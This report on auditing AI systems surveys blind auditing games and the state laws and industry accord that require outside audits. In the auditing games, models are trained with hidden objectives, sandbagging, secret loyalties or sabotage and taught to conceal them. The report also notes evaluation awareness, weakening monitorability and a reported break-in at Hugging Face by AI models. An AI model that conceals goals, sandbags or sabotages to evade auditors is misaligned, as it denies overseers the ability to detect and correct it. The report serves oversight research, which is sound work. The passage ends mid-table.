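Evaluators have started to write their own rules. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025). AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, namely independence, access and transparency.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report shows why these conditions matter to a reader. It states that OpenAI had to approve the text, lists what the company supplied and explains why the main measurement failed. Readers who didn't know about the approval would trust the report too much, and without the explanation of the failure they might quote 11.3 hours as a finding. But a report could disclose all three and still describe a badly designed test. FedRAMP's R311 goes further, because A2LA also uses it to examine the assessors' skill. In September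 2026 Krywko wrote that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

METR doesn't present its work as an audit that the public can rely on. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR writes that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR still calls the evaluation an excellent step forward, and supports trying out such methods before formal oversight adds friction. It says much the same of the four-company exercise. A government that treated either report as a certificate would go against METR's advice.

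Apollo Research wants to move closer to auditing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier, such as the incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make and that evaluators inside the company would check:

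1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The company would detect any reasoning that led towards it.

An assessor could check parts of the first and third claims much as a 3PAO checks a system, by examining how the model was rewarded in training and whether the activity logs were complete. The second claim is hard to check because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The fourth may be getting harder to support, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

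Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries but describes its proposals as a minimal starting point. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give the findings little weight when deciding what to build.

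## Can auditors find a fault planted in a model?

Evaluators rarely learn what they missed in a frontier model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known fault into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. If the researchers also vary what the auditors can see, they can measure how much more auditors find with white-box access or training data than by testing outputs alone.

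### One model and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The fault they planted imitates a real problem in chatbot training. A developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

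The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal doing so. The model learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly, and it even exploited biases that the second stage of training had left out.

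Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective. The three with access to the model's internals and training data identified it. The fourth, which could only send requests and read the outputs, did not.

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into features a person can often label. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search the data for mentions of it and find a document explaining the supposed bias, rather than having to guess from the outputs alone what connected dozens of seemingly unrelated quirks.

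This result is good evidence that auditors can find a concealed objective, but much weaker evidence that access to the model's internals or training data helps them. It comes from one planted fault and one team that had only the model's outputs. If access made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the output-only team. That team lacked both the internals and the training data, so the result can't show which of the two it needed.

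The teams also had a harder task than some certifiers would, because they had to explain the model's behaviour. A certifier might refuse a certificate simply because the model kept putting chocolate in recipes, without knowing why it did so.

Marks and colleagues later tried other methods in tests that were not blind. Two ways of getting the model to write text outside its usual role as an assistant revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, so an auditor with that kind of access could find clues by reading enough samples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Both methods failed almost completely on their version. The researchers found one internal feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but they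 ran no blind audit, so they don't know whether it would have led a team to the objective.

### More models and automated auditors

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later researchers have mostly used AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to success, which is consistent with the result from human teams. But Anthropic had used this model while developing the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

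A newer tool translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits driven by a hidden motivation. According to the technical paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, agents with the tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without access to the training data.

All of this concerns one kind of fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 different behaviours, each planted in four ways, for a total of 56 models. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. All 56 were trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten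 final guesses was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Chosen openings for the model's replies, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
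| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that the best white-box tool scored 44% on this benchmark. The best output-only tools scored higher, so deeper access gave no advantage here, unlike in the 2025 audit. The output-only tools need more than a customer account, since developers often don't let customers feed a model raw text or write the start of its replies. But a developer could allow both without showing anyone the weights.

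The way the researchers planted the fault affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some white-box tools produced useful evidence that the agent did not use. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better auditor might have used this evidence, so the white-box figures partly measure the agent's skill. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

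*Introspection Adapters* also reports its own method, which adds a small set of weights that make a model describe what it has learned. The method succeeded 59% of the time. The paper reports 53% for the next-best method, but *AuditBench* reports 58% for the best output-only tool, so the real lead may be only one percentage point.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on tests. This problem is different, and it matters more for certifying that a model is not dangerous. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones. With 160 person-hours and access to the models' outputs and activations, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging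 model and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. After up to 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

The first team was trying to fool the auditors, so the result applies better to a malicious developer than to an honest one with a flawed model. The study also used only one team of auditors, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured a general detection rate.

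Training was nevertheless the most useful method the auditors tried. Training on a single correct worked answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It couldn't reliably identify those models, because some of the sound ones improved too. This hardly matters to a certifier who only wants to know the most a model can do, since the certifier can train every model on an example before measuring it. The method needs tasks with known answers, and full performance might be harder to restore in a model whose sandbagging arose on its own rather than being planted.

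Other work supports letting auditors train the model further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that further training on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them. It does not yet compare the method with others. Access to training data can help as well. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), audits that used only the model's outputs missed a planted political loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, while a review of the training data picked out planted examples.

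Auditors with some kinds of deeper access still do better on some faults than auditors who see only a model's outputs. Access to a model's activations has not given auditors a dependable advantage. Training data and permission to train the model look more useful. Reviewing the data is probably easier in these experiments than it would be for a frontier model, though, because the researchers planted their faults with a limited set of examples, and a frontier developer's training data is vastly larger.

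### Why looking inside can fail

White-box tools can seem to work when asking the model would have done just as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the tools from the effect of asking. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts given to the model. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

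Some of the models gave true explanations of their rule, and for these, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. For models that gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which calculate how strongly each fact affected the decision, improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Several other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. These small gains are disappointing because auditors would value white-box access most when a model's explanations are false.

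Faults that nobody planted may be even harder to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code would return. The names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, since it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

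The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped auditors find planted faults, did not improve its predictions. Their output often identified both the relevant part of the request and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. An auditor who could send requests could have found out much more easily by making the change and running the model again.

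The tools may have done better on planted faults partly because the usual planting methods leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 "model organisms", or models with planted behaviours. They planted each of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, by several methods, and adjusted the training so that every version showed the behaviour about equally often. The white-box tools' success still varied widely. The behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training, which is more realistic.

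Whether a tool helps an auditor also depends on the kind of fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models. Three white-box tools all helped an auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

These tools can also report faults that aren't there. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters missed some of their seven planted behaviours and consistently described wrong ones instead. Their own version detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false descriptions, though many remained. It also needs the data used to train the behaviour into the model. Before refusing a certificate because of such a report, a certifier would need to confirm the fault, most obviously by getting the model to show it in its outputs.

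### What a clean set of tests allows

When output tests find no failures, the auditor can still bound the model's failure rate. After *n* clean, independent tests, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is how 900 clean requests gave a limit of 1 in 300. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million clean tests. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

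Even this modest guarantee depends on assumptions that are easy to break. One is that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 requests, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike. The auditor then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The tests must also resemble real use. If a share *q* of real requests is of a kind that the tests never include, the model could fail on all of them, so the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

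(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

With 3,000 clean tests and *q* at just 1%, this is about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures in a million uses. Three million tests of the same kind would only reduce that to about 10,000. The auditor should therefore find out what the other 1% of users are asking instead of adding more tests.

Evaluation awareness invalidates the bound in the same way. Models do seem to distinguish real use from tests, since Anthropic found internal signs that Claude suspected a test in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined.

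A planted fault may also depend on a trigger that is very rare in ordinary use. If one request in ten million triggers the fault, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.03% chance of including such a request. Auditors therefore search for faults instead of sampling at random, but finding none doesn't establish how often the model fails, as with AIUC-1's imitation attacks. Theoretical results also show that some faults can remain undetected after any practical amount of output testing.

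### The argument over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access before any of these experiments were run. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so an output test can find only the faults that appear on the inputs the auditor chooses to try. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. White-box access lets the auditor run stronger attacks and train the model further, and the developer's data and records help the auditor decide where to look.

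The later experiments support the points about training and data fairly well, but they give less support to the hope that auditors could understand a model's internals well enough to rule faults out. Casper and colleagues, for example, consider whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed answers. That is true if the information is absent, but the classifier might simply be too weak to find it. An auditor who relied on that result would still be relying on an incomplete search, as they would be if they had only checked the chatbot's answers.

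Developers object to deeper access mainly because their weights or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors either run their tools on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights, or work on site as nuclear inspectors do. This would answer much of the objection, although an interface that is both flexible and secure is still hard to build. The EU's AI Act is more cautious and lets an assessor ask for the model only after other reasonable means have failed.

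There is also a good case for output tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls them the minimum for any informative audit because they give concrete evidence about the particular system, whatever is inside it. It also says their results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice, but that claim is too strong if the model can recognise a test.

Output tests are most useful when they find a failure. A single disclosure by the job applicants' chatbot, for example, disproves a claim that it never reveals the notes. Output tests also measure common failures well. An auditor who sees 30 errors in 3,000 representative requests can say the error rate is probably between about 0.7% and 1.4%, which is precise enough for many decisions.

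Auditors can find serious faults that a model doesn't conceal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the results. He identified all five models correctly. The tester's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging hid clear examples of sabotage in single conversations. A certifier who read only the summary scores would have passed the other two. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious conversations himself, which is a skill an accreditor could test.

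For some narrow systems, outputs may be nearly all an auditor needs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, built 32 models that use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict how the patient will fare. They planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, audited each flawed model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so all three misses were on the same model. Because of this agreement, Liu and Yang did not treat the runs as independent, and they put the lower limit on the success rate at 80% rather than about 88%.

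Access to the weights barely changed how accurately GPT-6 Astra described two of the sound models. These models are much easier to audit than a chatbot because they always give the same number for the same patient, the auditor can change one fact while holding the other 24 fixed, and they can't detect that they are being tested. A simple program found all 24 flaws, though the people who wrote it knew what kinds to look for.

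GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that didn't hold up. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. To complete the audit, a hospital would need somebody to sort through the reports.

The access a certifier needs therefore depends on what the certificate claims. Representative outputs are enough to certify how often a stroke model or a hiring tool makes ordinary errors. A certifier should at least be able to train a model before certifying that it lacks some dangerous ability. None of these experiments would justify certifying that a frontier model has no hidden objective, whatever access the auditor had.

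Planted faults could still be used in an exam for accrediting auditors, because the examiner would know the right answers, as A2LA does in its exercise on 20 security controls. The exam should include sound models, since the British auditors wrongly flagged every one they were given. It should also plant faults in several different ways and change them often, or firms will learn to find only the kinds it uses.

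## Illinois requires an annual audit of frontier developers

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will mostly check whether the company followed the rules it wrote on catastrophic risks. The auditor won't have to show that a model is safe or that it has no hidden objective.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. California and New York already had similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice. Some of the Illinois duties begin in January 2027, a year before the audits.

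### Which companies and which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model must be audited if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

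New York employers can decide for themselves that a hiring tool falls outside the city's law. An AI developer would find that much harder in Illinois, where coverage depends on revenue and computing power, which are both numbers. But these criteria measure size, so a company with revenue of $400 million needs no audit, even if its model is very dangerous.

The Act concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot's disclosure of confidential notes about job applicants is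 far outside this definition.

### What the auditor examines

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

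Before releasing a new model, the company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The company sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The auditor checks compliance with the whole of Section 10 of the Act, which contains all of these duties. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15. This omission is odd, since a company might be tempted to hide an incident. But the framework must say how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the company did what it described.

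Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a company's models. This rule is the most likely to lead an auditor to examine how a model behaves. If a developer writes that its model gives no useful help with nerve agents, the auditor might want to know whether that's true. But the Act excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor could probably stop after confirming that the company had decent evidence for it.

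The auditor's report must say whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

### Access and publication

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible for documents that might help someone steal a model or build a weapon. However, auditors normally keep working papers so that others can check their conclusions later, and an auditor without notes would have few records for them to check.

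Microsoft's dispute with FedRAMP over diagrams lasted years partly because nobody had settled in advance what the company had to give its reviewers. Illinois could have a similar problem. Apart from the unredacted documents, the Act names no specific items that developers must hand over. It sets no deadline for handing materials over and appoints nobody to decide what is reasonably necessary. It also doesn't mention access to the weights or permission to test the model, and an auditor who only has to confirm that a test took place would find it hard to argue that either was necessary.

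Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general's right to see the report is also subject to these redactions. Anthropic's redactions to a report on its research removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so this could be a serious limit.

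The developer might also avoid an unfavourable report. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, and the audit clause does not stop it from dismissing an auditor whose draft it dislikes and hiring another. When an American public company changes its financial auditor, it has to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule would be easy to add to the Illinois law.

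### Penalties

A developer that has no audit, publishes no report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and trivial for the biggest developers.

Bad publicity would probably hurt the developer more. An honest report of a material deviation also gives the attorney general evidence for a penalty, so the developer has a reason to prefer an auditor who finds no deviations. The Act does not penalise the auditor for careless work, and the developer can keep using a model after an unfavourable report.

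### How the auditor compares with a 3PAO

| | Illinois auditor | FedRAMP assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The developer | The cloud provider |
| Who approves the firm | Nobody | A2LA accredits it and FedRAMP recognises it |
| Required skill | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts | Set roles for each assessment, and a practical exercise on 20 controls |
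| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | Impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17020 and R311 |
| Advising the client | No explicit ban | Normally a two-year gap for the same service |
| What the firm checks against | The Act and the developer's own framework | Requirements that FedRAMP sets |
| Who reads the report | The state and the public, with redactions | FedRAMP and agencies |
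| Sanctions for poor work | None in the Act | Corrective plan, suspension of new work, removal |

Illinois does better on publication. Its ban on fees that depend on the result also helps by preventing the most obvious way of buying a good report. But a developer can still choose a different firm the next year, which gives auditors a reason to please it. Gujarat removed that pressure by assigning auditors at random.

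The Act doesn't define the financial interests it bans. The ban would presumably stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it might not stop a large accounting firm from selling the same developer consulting worth ten times the audit fee. The firm would have to disclose the consulting if it counted as a conflict of the people doing the audit, but disclosure wouldn't reduce the firm's incentive to keep the consulting contract.

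No official body accredits, licenses or registers the auditor. The Act requires demonstrated competence but doesn't specify to whom the firm must demonstrate it. In practice, the developer will be the first to judge the firm's competence. The attorney general could argue in court that an audit by an obviously unqualified firm didn't meet the Act's requirements, but only after the audit was over.

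Illinois could have gone further, with little new administration, by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy it will already be collecting. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay their share of the state's cost of running the Act.

### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean

The Illinois General Assembly requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements, which cover matters such as planning, evidence and the wording of the auditor's opinion. These rules don't help anyone judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was any good.

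The Act doesn't mention the AICPA or require the auditor to be an accountant, so legislators may simply have meant respectable auditing practice. Several candidates could fill the gap.

The AICPA's attestation standards are the closest existing fit for this audit. Accountants already use them for SOC 2 examinations, and can use them to report whether a company met stated requirements. The standards require criteria that different accountants would apply in reasonably consistent ways. A promise to run a named test before every release would meet that condition, but a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" probably wouldn't.

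An auditor could also use GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. GAO wrote them for audits of public programmes, which often examine controls and compliance, and they require audit organisations to undergo outside peer review. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is more specific to AI but mostly covers independence, access and transparency. An auditor could combine all three. Until a regulator or court chooses a standard, two auditors could follow different ones and both say they had complied with the Act.

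### Following a framework and having a safe model

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about making biological weapons before release, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. A new model scores 55%, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. The developer has complied with its framework, and the auditor can confirm this from the questions, the answers, the date of the test and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

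The model may still be dangerous despite a clean audit report. It might have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, the questions might have covered the wrong skills, or 60% might have been far too high a limit. None of these faults would be a deviation from the framework. If another developer skipped the test for a small update, its auditor would have to consider reporting a material deviation, even if the update turned out to be harmless.

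The Act lets developers set their own thresholds. A framework must describe how the company sets them and how it draws on national and international standards, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. A vague or modest framework is therefore safer for the company than an ambitious one, because it is harder to violate. Publication limits this problem somewhat, since rivals, journalists and regulators can read the framework and object if it is weak.

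An audit of compliance is still worth having because a developer under pressure to release a model might skip a test or run it after the release. An auditor with the records could usually discover this, while an outsider seldom would. ISO/IEC 42001 certification provides a similar check, but the Illinois audit is stronger because the public can read the report and the company can be fined for ignoring its own procedure.

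A developer could wrongly advertise a clean report as proof that its models are safe, as some New York employers presented bias audits as proof of fairness. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may help prevent this, since such a claim might violate the same law the developer was audited against.

### California's register and Virginia's study

Illinois left open who may call themselves an AI auditor, and other states have started to address that question. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a way for private verification organisations to assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to the trade news site CIO Dive.

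SB 813 leaves the standards to working groups. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the bill asks California's Government Operations Agency to convene these groups, which will develop standards and procedures for the verifiers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework the first in the nation and argues that California had to act because Washington would not.

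The Transparency Coalition says AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts an AI audit to register first. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, had a version of the bill on its legislative tracker in June 2026 that gave the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the register. That version let a state agency investigate violations, remove auditors from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. It also barred auditors from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle, which is useful for junior auditors whose firms want to keep a client happy.

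Registration is weaker than accreditation. With a register, the public can see who the auditors are and the state can remove the worst of them, which is more than Illinois has. But A2LA watches assessors work through an exercise with known answers before it recommends them to FedRAMP, and registration doesn't show that an auditor has that kind of skill. The register will become more valuable if California requires auditors to meet the working groups' standards before they can join.

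It's also unclear whether California's rules will apply to the auditors that Illinois requires. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes minimum standards for audits carried out under state statutes. If the final law is that narrow, a California firm auditing a California developer for Illinois might not need to register. If it is broader, Illinois audits would still begin a year before the deadline in the June version.

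Virginia is at an earlier stage and does not yet license independent AI auditors. Its HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs a legislative commission on technology to study such licensing and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

### The White House accord

Six companies have meanwhile agreed to hire auditors much sooner. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

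1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

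Auditors have a harder job under the third layer than under the Illinois audit, because the accord expects them to notice when a company's controls fail even though it follows its framework. But the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do this. Desai complained in November that it also doesn't define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks and then publish a favourable report.

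Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. As the article discloses, Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from such rules. The criticism is still right. Illinois's rules on fees, financial interests and disclosure address part of it, but the state doesn't set specific qualifications for assessors or require quality review of their work either.

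On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. They will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for their board committees to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

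This order is awkward because each company is due to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for having standards to audit against. If the standards aren't ready by then, the auditor may be tempted to help write them, which would create the conflict that Desai describes. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the companies are hiring auditors to monitor a model's safety or to assess whether controls work, which are different jobs.

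The accord may influence the Illinois audits. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices for AI safety. Illinois requires auditors to follow best practices and developers to explain how they incorporate those the industry agrees on. The companies could therefore write much of the standard for their own audits, unless someone else writes better practices first.

Illinois will also let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, if there is one. The accord is unlikely to qualify, because the equivalent must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, and the accord doesn't require anything.

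### Mandating audits before there is a profession

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings, its witness told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards and any professional framework for judging auditors. The witness said that a register without these would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but New York City's experience supports its point. The city required audits from a profession with no accreditation, and many of the published reports contained impossible ratios.

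Supporters answer that waiting is riskier. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", the Illinois Senate Democrats reported. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill, compares AI auditors to financial auditors, who put their reputation at risk with every audit they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example also shows that reputational risk does not always prevent a bad audit, since Andersen had an excellent reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway.

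The history of financial auditing is a better argument for acting early. Congress required audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in 1933, and American accountants didn't adopt their generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. The legal requirement helped create the standards. But accountants already had state licences in 1933, and they largely agreed on how to add up a company's assets. AI auditors have no comparable licence and agree much less on how to measure a model's danger.

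The audit that Illinois requires doesn't seem premature. Experienced compliance auditors, working with a few model specialists, could check most of a framework today. Few companies are large enough to need an audit, so a small number of auditors might be enough, and developers have almost 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the requirement. The chamber's objection would be much stronger against a law that required auditors to certify that models are safe.

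Illinois still had no good reason to leave the choice of auditor entirely to the developer. The state agency must publish its first yearly report on the Act, with any changes it recommends, by 1 January 2029. The report is an obvious opportunity to propose a list of approved auditors, but by then every large developer will have chosen its own auditor at least once.

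## Proposals to accredit AI auditors and grade their audits

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but nobody will approve the auditors, and readers will have no standard way to compare how thorough two audits were. In January 2026, before the Illinois law passed, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading each audit by how much confidence it supports, accrediting auditors, and setting up a body to inspect their work. In June, two members of Congress published a draft law under which a federal centre would license auditors.

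Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company contributed to the January proposal. All three organizations could gain from a larger market for audits, but the contributors also know more about auditing than most legislators do.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposed grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), describe the audit rather than the company, so an AAL-3 audit could provide high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

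| Level | Time and scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
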